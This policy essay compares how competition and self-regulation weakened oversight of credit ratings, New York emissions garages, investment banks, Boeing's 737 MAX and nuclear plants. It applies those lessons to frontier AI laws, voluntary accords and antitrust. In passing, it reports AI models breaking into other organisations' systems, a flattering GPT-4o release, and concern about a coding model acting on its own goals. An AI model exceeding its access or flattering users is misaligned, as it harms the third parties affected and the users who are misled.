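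Ratings rose most for heavily indebted companies, which had the most to gain from a better rating. This is consistent with agencies trying to please their customers. Another possible explanation is that Fitch happened to grow in industries whose companies were becoming safer or harder to judge. Becker and Milbourn found no sign that Fitch's growth followed profits or borrowing, and company accounts predicted defaults just as well where Fitch was strong. *Does Increased Competition Affect Credit Ratings?* (Bae, Kang and Wang, 2015) further controlled for unobserved differences between industries and found no relation between Fitch's market share and the level of ratings. The case that competition inflated corporate ratings is therefore credible but unsettled. Both papers concern corporate bonds, so their findings don't explain the failed ratings of mortgage securities in the 2008 crisis.

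The effect may also depend on who the new competitor is. *Does competition improve sovereign credit rating quality*, which covers government debt from 2000 to 2016, found that Moody's and S&P gave higher ratings after Fitch gained market share but lower ones after DBRS, another rival, did. Pressure from regulators weakened the temptation to inflate ratings. Becker and Milbourn also mention that competition seems to have good effects among stock analysts. Investors who use analysts' advice pay for it indirectly and soon learn whether it was right, whereas a corporate bond may not mature for 10 or 20 years.

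### Emissions tests in New York

New York State requires cars to pass an emissions test at licensed private garages. The state fixes the price, so garages can't compete by charging less, but they can attract customers by passing their cars. *Customer-Driven Misconduct* (Bennett, Pierce and colleagues, 2013) found that failing a car made its owner 11% less likely to come back the following year. The test cost $27 or less, but most garages also sell repairs and servicing, which can be worth thousands of dollars a year per car.

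The study covered 28 million tests at 11,423 garages between 2007 and 2010, and recorded how many rival garages stood within about two city blocks of each one. Each extra rival raised the pass rate by a little under 0.1 percentage points, after adjustments for a car's make, model, age, mileage and area. Because only 7% of cars failed, this means that for each extra rival, a garage passed roughly one in every 100 cars that would otherwise have failed. The first rival had about three times the average effect.

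Bennett and colleagues checked whether drivers in busy areas look after their cars better, or garages there learn tricks from one another, by looking at 442 garages that tested only their owners' vehicles, such as a city's police cars. These garages had no customers to lose, and they did not pass more cars when there were more other garages nearby.

The testing rules allowed an even better check for cheating. The test reads a car's computer, and a mechanic can hide a fault by erasing the computer's memory before the test. Erasing it also resets several indicators, which become ready again only after the car has been driven for a while. The rules allowed two unready indicators on cars from model years 1996 to 2000 but only one on newer cars, so the trick was easier with older cars. Extra competition raised pass rates for the older cars but had almost no effect on the newer ones. Better maintenance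 probably doesn't explain this difference, since its effect would be unlikely to stop at exactly the model year when the limit changed.

New garages, many of which closed within two years, responded about four times as strongly to nearby rivals as established garages did. But competition probably accounts for only part of the cheating. Earlier studies of an older kind of test in California, Mexico and New York estimated that garages fraudulently passed 20% to 50% of the cars that should have failed. Pierce and Snyder, in *Discretion and manipulation by experts*, found that when a state tightened its limits, more than half of the cars newly at risk of failing passed immediately. An extra garage nearby makes the cheating slightly worse. The larger cause may be that car owners choose and pay their own inspectors, although even a garage with no neighbour within two blocks still competes with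 garages further away.

In 2010 the state carried out nearly 7,000 audits to enforce its rules, some of them undercover, and revoked 66 licences and suspended 109. Those revocations and suspensions affected fewer than one garage in 50, so a garage could reasonably expect to get away with some leniency.

### Investment banks under voluntary supervision

In the early 2000s, no American agency had legal authority to supervise the parent companies of the big investment banks. Hamilton (2008), in *SEC's Consolidated Supervised Entities Program Ended*, traces this gap to the Gramm-Leach-Bliley Act, a 1999 banking law. In 2004 the banks volunteered for supervision by the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), partly because this spared their European businesses from European Union supervision, according to SEC Actions' *The Collapse of Bear Stearns And The SEC’s Requests For Additional Authority*.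 In return, the SEC let their brokerage arms calculate how much capital they needed with a new method based largely on the banks' own risk models. The SEC directly oversaw Bear Stearns, Goldman Sachs, Lehman Brothers, Merrill Lynch and Morgan Stanley.

These banks competed hard in mortgage securities, which were very profitable until 2007, and a cautious bank risked losing business to the others. That July, Charles Prince, the chief executive of Citigroup, described the same pressure in lending for corporate buyouts, saying that as long as the music was playing, "you've got to get up and dance".

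The SEC Office of Inspector General's *SEC's Oversight of Bear Stearns and Related Entities* (2008) found that SEC staff knew Bear Stearns's mortgage holdings had grown for years and exceeded its internal limits. They also knew that the firm had borrowed heavily and that its risk managers were short of staff and sometimes of expertise in mortgage securities, but they did not make it cut back. Bear Stearns had met the capital and liquidity requirements of the SEC's supervision programme. In March 2008 lenders stopped lending to it within a week, and JPMorgan Chase bought it with support from the Federal Reserve.

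By late September none of the five was still an independent investment bank. Lehman had gone bankrupt, Merrill had agreed to a sale, and Goldman and Morgan Stanley had moved under the Federal Reserve's supervision. SEC chairman Christopher Cox ended the programme. In *Statement of Chairman Cox on IG Reports Regarding CSE Program* (2008), he said the crisis had made it abundantly clear that "voluntary regulation does not work", and that the banks' freedom to withdraw had weakened the programme.

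This explanation was convenient for Cox because it put more blame on the law than on his own staff, who had noticed the warning signs and done little about them. Compulsory supervision was not enough either, since Citigroup, which the Federal Reserve supervised by law, needed a government rescue that November. The inspector general did not try to establish why Bear Stearns collapsed, and nobody has isolated the effect of competition as Bennett and colleagues did for garages. The case is therefore better evidence about what happens when a company can opt out of supervision than about the effect of competition.

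Many accounts of the crisis make a stronger accusation, that the 2004 programme let the banks borrow far more than before. They say an old rule had kept a bank's debts below 12 or 15 times its capital, and that afterwards some banks borrowed more than 30 times theirs. A bank with $30 of assets for every dollar of its own capital is ruined if those assets lose just over 3% of their value. The inspector general's report gave the accusation some support by noting that the programme set no limit on leverage, the ratio of a bank's assets or debts to its capital.

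But the same report shows that the old rule let brokers either keep their debts below 15 times their capital or hold capital worth at least 2% of certain sums, mostly money that customers owed them. SEC officials later said that the large firms had long used the second test, and that both tests applied to the brokerage arm, not the parent company. In 2009 the Government Accountability Office reported that three of the four banks it had examined had higher ratios of assets to equity in 1998, at least 28 to 1, than in 2006.

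So the programme probably did not remove a limit that had been restricting the banks' borrowing. It may still have made borrowing easier by relying on the banks' own models, and it set no fixed limit on leverage, which rose again before the crisis.

### The Boeing 737 MAX

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) must certify a new airliner before it can carry passengers, but it lets some of the manufacturer's employees do much of the checking. Boeing paid its employees who did this work, called "authorized representatives", but they were supposed to represent the FAA's interests.

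Boeing came under pressure when its rival Airbus began selling the A320neo, which used less fuel than earlier jets of its size. In July 2011 American Airlines, long a Boeing customer, ordered 260 Airbus planes. Within weeks Boeing decided to put new engines on the 737, a design from the 1960s, instead of developing a new plane. The larger engines changed how the plane handled in some conditions, so Boeing added software called MCAS that could push the nose down without a command from the pilots. MCAS relied on a single sensor, although the plane had two.

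Airlines wanted to avoid expensive simulator training for their pilots. Boeing promised Southwest Airlines $1 million off each plane if the 737 MAX required such training. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020) describes how the effort to save time and avoid this training affected what the FAA learned.

- In 2012 a Boeing test pilot took more than ten seconds to respond when MCAS activated in a simulator, and found the result "catastrophic". Federal guidance assumed that pilots would respond within four seconds. Four authorized representatives knew about the test, and the committee found no evidence that any of them told the FAA.
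- In 2013 Boeing employees planned to describe MCAS as an addition to an existing system, because calling it new might lead to more certification work and training. An authorized representative agreed.
- In 2016 Boeing made MCAS more powerful. Hours later it asked the FAA to let it remove MCAS from the pilots' manual, and the officials who agreed did not know about the change.

In October 2018 a faulty sensor reading set off MCAS on a Lion Air flight in Indonesia, and the pilots lost control. The same thing happened on an Ethiopian Airlines flight less than five months later. The two crashes killed 346 people.

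There is plenty of evidence that Boeing was in a hurry. Managers kept a countdown clock in a conference room, cut 2,000 hours from one part of the testing, and turned down an extra airspeed indicator partly because of its cost. In a 2016 survey, 39% of the authorized representatives who replied felt "undue pressure". But Democratic staff wrote the House committee's report, and Republicans on the committee called it partisan, according to Airline Weekly's *737 MAX Accidents 'Horrific Culmination' of Boeing, FAA Missteps, House Says*. Most of the report's evidence comes from Boeing's own documents, so the facts are hard to dismiss, but they can't show how Boeing would have behaved without competition from Airbus.

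Critics of Boeing also blame its 1997 merger with McDonnell Douglas, after which they think its managers cared more about profits and less about engineering. The FAA deferred to Boeing on more than the 737 MAX. Its managers had also overruled their own experts about lightning protection on the 787, a larger plane that did not compete with the A320neo. Poor maintenance records contributed to the Lion Air crash, but they don't explain why Boeing had let one bad sensor endanger the plane.

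Boeing and the FAA both suggested that the certification complied with the rules. A draft FAA review, written between the crashes, found no breaches but noted some questionable assumptions. The committee answered that if a compliant plane could crash twice in five months, the rules were at fault. Boeing later changed MCAS to use both sensors and recommended simulator training after all. In January 2021, it admitted in a settlement with the Justice Department that two of its technical pilots had deceived the FAA about MCAS.

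The crashes cost Boeing billions of dollars, as Levin (2020) reported in *Boeing crashes were the “horrific culmination” of multiple mistakes, House report says*, so its managers had a very strong financial reason to prevent them. The managers seem to have underestimated the danger while they were aware every day of what a delay would cost.

### How frontier AI compares

| | Credit ratings | Emissions tests | Investment banks | Boeing | Frontier AI |
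|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who pays the checker? | The bond issuer | The car owner | The government, but the banks supplied the risk models | Boeing | Often nobody, but the company provides access and computing |
| How fast do rivals move? | Over years | A driver can switch the same day | Daily | Over years | Every few months |
| Who bears the harm? | Investors | People who breathe the air | Owners and lenders, then the whole economy | Passengers and crew, then Boeing | Customers or strangers, depending on the fault |
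| How soon does failure show? | Up to decades later | Rarely for any one car | After years, then within days | Within 17 months of entering service | At once for some faults, perhaps never for others |
| Does a regulator stand behind? | Yes, but with little control over ratings before 2008 | Yes, with audits and licences | Yes, but the banks could leave | Yes, with full legal powers | Only partly, and it varies by country |

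Unlike Moody's and the garages, METR and Transluce take no fee from the companies they assess. But those companies still choose their evaluators. If they give the best access to the most agreeable ones, a growing number of evaluators could make evaluations less reliable, as Becker and Milbourn found with credit ratings when Fitch grew. AI evaluators also have less bargaining power than Moody's had, because many investors can't buy a bond without a rating, while an AI company can sell a model that no outsider has approved. Gray Swan's tests of public models come closest to the ratings that Moody's published without being paid.

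Boeing's staff had several years to act on their colleagues' warnings. An AI company that replaces its best model every few months has much less time, and OpenAI planned the launch party for GPT-4o before its testers had finished. But an AI company can also withdraw or change a model within days, as OpenAI did with its flattering version of GPT-4o, whereas the 737 MAX stayed grounded for 20 months. Acting quickly helps with faults that the company notices early, but not once somebody has stolen the model's weights.

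The first rival had the largest effect on garages, which suggests that this pressure doesn't require many competitors. In race models, too, the risk can be high with only two teams. But New York's fixed prices left garages with few ways to compete other than leniency. AI companies can also compete on price, speed and quality, so they have less need to be lenient to attract customers.

The pollution from a car that should have failed its test mostly harms people other than its owner. Misuse of an AI model also mostly harms people other than the user, and a user whom one model refuses can try another within seconds. However, every driver with a faulty car wanted the garage to cheat, while most people who complain about an AI model's refusals have an innocent purpose. An AI company can therefore please many customers by making its safeguards more accurate, without weakening them. Boeing's case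 is more worrying because it sold airlines an unsafe plane even though it was sure to suffer if their passengers died. An AI company has even less commercial reason to prevent harm to strangers when nobody can trace that harm to it.

Failures become visible sooner in some industries than in others. Investigators had flight recorders from both crashes and quickly saw what the crashes had in common. A bond rating may take decades to prove wrong, and a single generous rating may never be proved wrong, because even risky companies usually repay. AI failures could resemble either case, depending on whether anyone can tell that a model was involved. The comparison with ratings is limited, though, because researchers could eventually check thousands of ratings against actual defaults, whereas there are only a few frontier models and the worst failures people fear have not happened.

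American AI companies do not need an agency's certificate to release a frontier model, so in one sense they rely more on their own safeguards than Boeing did. They are more like the investment banks, which could withdraw from supervision, except that an AI company can also rewrite the standards it promised to meet. Bear Stearns met its supervisor's requirements and still collapsed, and a model could likewise pass every test in a company's safety framework and still be dangerous. But Bear Stearns failed because lenders refused to renew its loans, whereas a dangerous model might not cause its maker any financial trouble, so lenders and investors may have no reason to intervene.

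The FAA had the power to ground every 737 MAX in the United States, and used it three days after the second crash. That power had not prevented either crash, because the FAA relied on Boeing's employees to tell it what they knew about MCAS. A government with the power to stop a dangerous AI model would have the same problem if it learned about the model only from the company selling it.

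## Where self-regulation held, and what law adds

American nuclear power is the usual example of self-regulation that worked. In March 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. That December the country's utilities founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) to inspect one another's plants. Joseph Rees studied INPO in his 1994 book *Hostages of Each Other*. The title refers to the utilities' belief that another bad accident at any plant could ruin them all.

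### How utilities inspect one another

The National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill and Offshore Drilling described INPO's methods when it considered whether oil companies should copy them. Every two years, INPO sends a team of about 20 people to each site. Roughly a third are permanent inspectors, a third are on long-term loan from the industry, and the rest come from other utilities for that one visit. The team spends two weeks studying the plant's data and two weeks on site, where it watches operators handle simulated emergencies. INPO then grades the site from 1 (best) to 5.

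Once a year INPO's president takes the utilities' chief executives into a private room and reveals every site's grade. There were 26 chief executives at the time of the commission's report. About 40% of sites get a 1, the best grade, and 10–15% get a 3 or a 4. A chief executive whose plant gets a 4 has to explain why on the spot. A 5 leads to a shutdown, and INPO had not given one since the late 1980s.

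Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, a mutual insurer owned by the companies it covers, also uses INPO's grades to set premiums, and charges the best sites less. A utility that left INPO would have to show the insurer that it had equally good oversight elsewhere, and would probably lose its cover. If INPO finds serious problems at a plant, it tells the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal agency that can shut the plant down.

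Inspectors who run reactors themselves know where to look. The NRC's chair, Ho Nieh, said in Camacho's *A critical moment for the nuclear safety policeman* (2026) that INPO's process was "way more intrusive than anything the NRC does". INPO also monitors plants between visits. It collects data on everything from single components to a plant's monthly output, and lets utilities compare their reactors with the rest of the industry, according to the American Nuclear Society's *Jeff Place on INPO’s strategy for industry growth* (2026).

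Since the 1980s, emergency shutdowns have become much rarer, and the commission reported that a measure of radiation accidents had fallen to a sixth of its earlier level. INPO's contribution is hard to isolate because every utility joined, which left researchers no non-members to compare, and because the NRC was supervising the same plants throughout. The commission concluded only that INPO "does appear to have helped".

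INPO also does little to help outsiders judge a particular company. It keeps the grades secret, which makes it easier for utilities to be frank with one another. Membership is public, but it doesn't distinguish one plant from another because every plant belongs.

### Peach Bottom and Davis-Besse

INPO's inspectors began reporting serious problems at Philadelphia Electric's Peach Bottom plant in December 1984. INPO inspected again, met the company's managers and sent letters. Three Mile Island Alert, a campaign group, quotes a letter in which INPO's president told the company's chairman that standards at the plant were "unacceptably low". The plant kept running until 31 March 1987, when the NRC ordered it to shut down. The Los Angeles Times' *The Nation* (1987) reported that control room operators had repeatedly been caught sleeping.

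Philadelphia Electric then had to persuade the NRC to let it restart. An industry panel convened by INPO condemned its recovery plan, and several top executives eventually lost their jobs. According to the commission, this was when utilities learned to take INPO seriously. But INPO had been complaining for more than two years before the shutdown. Its criticism became much harder to ignore once the company was losing money every day and needed a regulator's permission to reopen.

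INPO and the NRC both failed at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio. In late 2001 the NRC wanted plants of this type to check quickly for cracked tubes in the lid of the reactor vessel. The owner, FirstEnergy, asked for more time, and the NRC let the plant run until February 2002. In March, workers repairing the cracks found a hole of 20 to 30 square inches through more than six inches of steel. Only a thin stainless steel lining, which was not designed to hold back the reactor's pressure, was doing so. The workers found the hole by chance, according to *Lessons-Learned From Davis-Besse Reactor Vessel Head Degradation*. GAO, the congressional watchdog, called it the industry's most serious safety issue since Three Mile Island.

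In a confidential report, INPO blamed the company for putting production ahead of safety and warned that other plants might be doing the same. The public learned of this only because someone leaked the report to The New York Times (Schaefer, 2002, *Lessons Learned From Davis-Besse*). An NRC task force found that the plant, the industry and the NRC itself had failed to study relevant experience properly.

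Several layers of checking help less than they seem to if they share a weakness. If three checks each miss 10% of faults and fail independently, all three will miss one fault in a thousand. If the second and third rely entirely on the first, they will all miss one in ten. In 2006 FirstEnergy's nuclear subsidiary admitted that its employees had misled the NRC about the state of the reactor, and agreed to pay $28 million. INPO, the industry's own oversight body, had no comparable power to punish lying.

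### Why selling reactors did not make them less safe

When INPO began, most American utilities were regional monopolies whose prices state regulators set, so one utility could help another run its reactor better without losing customers. But from the late 1990s, about half the country's reactors passed to companies that sold electricity in competitive markets, and critics feared that the new owners would cut corners.

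Hausman (2014), in *Corporate Incentives and Nuclear Safety*, compared the reactors that were sold with those that stayed under price regulation, before and after the sales. She found no loss of safety. If anything, the sold reactors had fewer fires, unplanned power changes and serious enforcement actions, and their workers received less radiation, even though they produced more electricity.

Hausman's explanation is that a reactor makes money only while it is running. Suppose, with invented figures, that a reactor earns $600,000 a day above its running costs, and that $5 million of maintenance would cut the chance of a 30-day shutdown by 40 percentage points. A shutdown would cost an owner in a competitive market $18 million, so the maintenance would save $7.2 million on average, more than it costs. A price-regulated utility that could recover three-quarters of the loss from its customers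 would save only $1.8 million.

Lei and Tsai (2019), in *Market deregulation and nuclear safety*, repeated part of the earlier analysis after correcting what they saw as errors in the data and methods. They found a much smaller reduction in unplanned emergency shutdowns, and it was not statistically significant when they left out 2008 and 2009. Competitive markets may not have made reactors safer, but neither study found that they made reactors more dangerous.

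Hausman gives three caveats to her result. Nobody can measure the risk of a catastrophe directly. An owner about to close a plant for good might skip some repairs, because it has no future profits to protect. And plants always need strict safety regulation, because the law limits what owners pay after a catastrophe and because her explanation depends on a regulator that will shut an unsafe plant. Davis-Besse stayed shut for two years, which cost FirstEnergy far more than an earlier inspection would have. FirstEnergy's managers, like Boeing's, had a strong financial reason to prevent what happened but did not act in time.

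An AI company doesn't face the same loss. OpenAI and Anthropic both disclosed in 2026 that their models had got into other organisations' systems, and both went on selling models. If a regulator had been able to take those models off the market for a month, the companies would have had a much stronger commercial reason to prevent the next incident.

### Promises kept under inspection

Short and Toffel (2010), in *Making Self-Regulation More Than Merely Symbolic*, studied which American industrial plants covered by the Clean Air Act kept a promise to police themselves. The plants had made the promise under a federal policy that reduced penalties for companies that found, reported and fixed their own violations. Plants were more likely to keep the promise when regulators watched them and their competitors closely, and less likely if they had made it under an explicit threat of punishment or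 had a poor record of obeying the law.

Ruvinsky, in *Virtue or Else*, sums up the finding as showing that regulators' monitoring matters more than their threats. This may be slightly overstated, because regulators probably threaten the plants they trust least, and some of those plants might have broken their promises anyway. Inspectors are also more worrying when they can punish what they find. Still, self-regulation seems to work worst for the companies that most need to change. The result about poor records fits this pattern, as does research on the chemical industry's Responsible Care programme, where weak rules let companies join without improving.

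### What AI has in place of INPO

In *Self-Regulation in the US Commercial Nuclear Power Industry*, Ellis (2015), who used to run INPO, asked why nobody had managed to replicate it elsewhere. He reminded his audience that the industry had cancelled 97 plants and lost billions of dollars. AI companies have not yet been through anything like that. They may fear that one disaster would turn the public against all of them, but in November 2026, after a summer of alarming incidents, investors still valued Anthropic at well over $1 trillion.

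AI companies have tried something like peer inspection once, in 2025, when Anthropic and OpenAI ran their own safety tests on each other's public models and published the results. But they don't send engineers into each other's offices, because they often compete for the same customers, whereas reactor operators can each sell all their electricity. The commission thought that trade secrets and competition law would make it harder for oil companies to copy INPO, and AI companies have at least as much to keep secret.

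AI companies also have no equivalent of the nuclear insurer. Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, argues that a specialised insurer, ideally a mutual, could make leading AI developers more careful about catastrophes. An insurer that covered only a few developers could study each one closely and charge the careless more. Trout thinks this is unlikely unless the law requires developers to buy such cover. He works for a company that insures AI, which gives him a commercial interest in the idea, but the nuclear case supports his argument. Nuclear utilities listen to their insurer partly because losing their cover would be serious, whereas an AI company can release a model without insurance.

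Even nuclear power may be losing some of this support. Camacho reports that only one of the nine companies in a federal programme for new reactors belongs to INPO's scheme for reactor suppliers, although several others say they may join. The NRC also plans fewer inspections, which Nieh justifies by citing the industry's strong safety culture. *The Importance of an Independent Nuclear Safety Regulator* (Center on Global Energy Policy, 2026) reports that participants in a roundtable worried that recent developments had challenged the NRC's independence too. If INPO succeeded partly because the NRC backed it, INPO's success is a poor reason to weaken the NRC.

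### California, New York and the EU

Lawmakers have begun to add some of the oversight that AI lacks. California's SB 53, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2025, applies mainly to frontier model developers whose annual revenue exceeds $500 million. They must publish a safety framework and follow it, report serious incidents to the state, and send it summaries of catastrophic risks from models they use internally. The law also forbids materially false statements about those risks and protects employees who report serious dangers.

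New York's RAISE Act is similar, but it gives companies 72 hours to report a safety incident, where California usually allows 15 days. It also sets up an office to oversee developers. Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated a weaker law than the legislature's original version, which would also have banned releasing models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, with fines of up to $30 million for repeat offences.

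The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce serious risks. A voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025, describes how they can show that they comply. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the whole code, Musk's xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused to sign. Companies that don't sign must still obey the Act. The European Commission can demand documents, test models and, if necessary, order a company to withdraw a model from the European market.

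| | What a company can be punished for | Largest fine | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | Breaking its own framework, hiding incidents or making false statements | $1 million per violation | In force since January 2026 |
| RAISE Act | Much the same | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | Due to take effect in January 2027 |
| EU AI Act, with the code as a guide | Failing to assess and reduce serious risks | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | Duties since August 2025, fines possible since August 2026 |

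The American fines are tiny for companies of this size. At its third-quarter rate, Anthropic takes in $1 million about every eight minutes. If a company could earn an extra $200 million by releasing a model before its safeguards were ready, a $1 million fine would not stop it, even if the fine were certain. The largest European fine for Anthropic at its current revenue would be about $2 billion, enough to deter the same release if the chance of paying it were above 10%. An official finding that a company had lied about safety might hurt it more than the fine, especially with recruits and customers who chose it for its caution.

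SB 53 also lets companies rewrite their frameworks, provided they publish the new version and their reasons within 30 days. In February 2026, Anthropic could therefore drop its promise to pause without breaking the law. The act punishes a company for breaking a promise still on its website, so a company worried about fines may promise less. The EU's rules are better in this respect because companies must reduce serious risks whatever they promise.

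Federal law may yet override the state laws. In December 2025 President Donald Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state rules on AI.

### A complaint under the new law

The first well-known accusation under SB 53 came within six weeks of the law taking effect. In February 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model that it treated as "high" risk for hacking under its own framework. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that this rating required safeguards against the model acting on goals of its own, and that OpenAI had broken California law by not putting them in place.

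OpenAI told Fortune that it was confident it had complied. It said the framework's wording was ambiguous and that it had meant to require these safeguards only when a model combined high hacking ability with long-range autonomy, the ability to work alone for long periods. Its tests and internal experts had found that GPT-5.3-Codex did not have this autonomy. But OpenAI acknowledged that it had no definitive way to measure autonomy and relied on indirect tests. Nathan Calvin, whose group had backed SB 53, said the wording did not look ambiguous to him.

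Even if the Midas Project was right, the model was not necessarily dangerous. OpenAI may have chosen sensible safeguards and described them badly. But a company can easily excuse itself if it writes an unclear rule, interprets it after a release and then measures whether it applies. Before 2026 the dispute would have ended there, but under SB 53 California's attorney general can take it to court. His department would not say whether it was investigating.

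### An accord without a penalty

On 29 September 2026, Trump and the leaders of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence: Amodei, Musk, OpenAI's Greg Brockman, Google's Sundar Pichai, Meta's Mark Zuckerberg and Nvidia's Jensen Huang. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the accord asks developers of frontier models for four layers of protection: internal controls, a team that checks them, an outside auditor, and an independent board committee that makes sure problems are fixed.

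The accord's written terms are well designed and include audits, which SB 53 does not require. But the accord sets no penalty and creates no legal duties. Trump called it "morally binding" and said that AI companies should police themselves. The accord also lets each company choose its own auditor, as Gujarat's factories did before the reform there. Deutscher (2026) notes in *Prominent tech CEOs sign voluntary White House AI safety accord* that the six companies had already adopted several of the measures, so signing required little change from them.

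All six signed the same text, so a signature can't distinguish a responsible company from an opportunist. Comments about the accord are slightly more informative. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, reports that Amodei told reporters the accord was only "a start", while Trump's adviser David Sacks declared that the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety. The accord mentions that its measures might one day become law. Until then, enforcing it would require arguing that a company deceived its customers by signing it and then ignoring it, which is difficult when the promises are so general.

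### When rivals agree to slow down

The accord also commits the companies to meet regularly and agree on safety standards. This could help them escape the race to the bottom described earlier. But agreements between rivals have carried legal risk under American competition law since the Sherman Act of 1890.

A cartel has the same structure as that race. Each member earns more if all of them restrict output, but each is tempted to cheat. An agreement to delay new models also restricts output, because customers wait longer for a better product and may pay more for the old one. The companies would say they were protecting the public, as cartels often have. In 1978 the Supreme Court considered a professional society that had forbidden engineers to compete on price, supposedly because cheap engineering was dangerous. The court ruled that companies cannot defend such an agreement by arguing that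 competition itself is harmful.

From 1952 the National Association of Broadcasters in the United States had a television code that set standards for programmes and limited advertising. Viewers probably liked having fewer commercials, but the limit on advertising time also let stations charge more for it. The Justice Department brought an antitrust suit in 1979. In 1982 a federal judge found that the code's rule against promoting two unrelated products in a short commercial was plainly illegal. The association settled, and by early 1983 it had abandoned the whole code, including the programme standards, which the government had not challenged.

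On 18 September 2026, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Musk's SpaceXAI. According to the Associated Press, they claim that the companies' leaders made an illegal agreement by publicly supporting slower AI development. The subscribers will have to prove an agreement, since rivals may lawfully hold the same opinion or even act alike. They may also struggle to show harm, because Anthropic and OpenAI both released stronger models that November. But defending such a case is expensive, and companies that lose can owe three times the damage they caused.

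Antitrust law lets an AI company pause by itself, publish its safety research, and join its rivals in asking Congress for rules. The company runs a greater legal risk if it agrees with them on a release date or a limit on computing power. The risk from Anthropic's conditional promises is somewhere in between. A public offer to match competitors' precautions is a sensible way to build cooperation, but a lawyer might call it an invitation to collude.

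Amodei has asked the government for a narrow waiver that would let companies discuss safety without risking antitrust liability. Altman replied that safety work doesn't need to wait for a waiver. That is true of most safety work, but companies would need one before agreeing to slow development. When the US Chamber of Commerce asked antitrust experts about the idea in November, most opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators.

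Guidance would be quicker, but it would not stop private suits like the subscribers'. Congress also granted a narrow waiver in 1990, giving the television industry three years to discuss voluntary standards on violence, and the three largest networks announced joint standards in 1992. Companies could use safety talks to compare prices or keep out newcomers, so a waiver for AI should at least require a government official in the room and published minutes. A law that set the same waiting period for everyone would avoid most of the problem, because companies would not need to agree on one among themselves.

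### Lobbying for rules

Amodei wants such a law, and his supporters take this as evidence that he is sincere. A binding rule constrains a company much more than a policy it can rewrite. It should also require more change from an opportunist than from a responsible company, which would have taken most of the precautions anyway.

But a company pays this cost only if the law passes. Suppose a law would cost an opportunist $2 billion, and a reputation for responsibility is worth $100 million, as in the earlier example. If the company's support raised the law's chance of passing by two percentage points, the expected cost of supporting it would be $40 million, which is less than the reputation is worth, so the company would support it. If its support raised the chance by ten points, the expected cost would be $200 million, and the company would keep quiet. Calls for regulation are therefore better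 evidence of responsibility when a bill is close to passing and the company's opinion matters.

A company's public statements are also better evidence when it takes the same position in private. In May 2023 Altman told the US Senate that the government should license powerful AI models. A month later TIME reported, based on documents it had obtained, that OpenAI had lobbied European officials to weaken parts of the AI Act. OpenAI might have had honest objections to those parts, but its lobbying was a better guide than Altman's testimony to which rules it would accept.

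Anthropic's record is better but mixed. In 2024 it asked California to weaken SB 1047, a stricter predecessor to SB 53, partly so that the state could not penalise companies before any harm had occurred. After lawmakers made many of the changes, Anthropic said that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs. OpenAI opposed the bill, and Governor Newsom vetoed it. Anthropic endorsed SB 53 shortly before it passed, but acknowledged that it mostly formalised what leading developers already did. A purely self-interested company that had already published a safety framework would also have welcomed a law requiring its rivals to publish theirs.

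In October 2025, Sacks went further and accused Anthropic of "a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". Regulatory capture means that an industry shapes rules to its own advantage, in this case to burden smaller competitors. This can happen, since a safety team that costs $50 million a year would barely affect Anthropic's finances but could bankrupt a start-up.

SB 53 is a poor example of a law that protects the leading companies, though, because most of its duties apply only to companies with more than $500 million in revenue. Amodei's proposed wait of 60 to 90 days would not obviously protect the leaders either, since it would hold back whichever company had the best model and give the others time to catch up. His proposal to put evaluators inside companies could burden smaller developers, however, unless the law exempted them or the government paid. Anthropic's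 business would also benefit more plainly from the restrictions it supports on China's access to AI chips, which would slow some of its strongest competitors.

Anthropic has made some sacrifices for its position even where no law has followed. In February 2026 it gave $20 million to a political group that supports AI regulation, though this was less than a day's revenue even then. A rival group, funded partly by Brockman and his wife, had raised about $125 million. The Trump administration's hostility has probably hurt Anthropic more than the donation did. Basu describes Amodei as a bogeyman for the president's supporters, and an opportunist selling to American businesses and government agencies would have had good reason to stop annoying them.

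The proposed waiting period is the most revealing part of Amodei's case, because it would bind Anthropic for much longer than the wait it has accepted voluntarily. An opportunist could still propose it while risking little, as long as the White House prefers self-policing. Anthropic would risk much more by supporting it if Congress were about to vote on it and the company had a new model ready to use.
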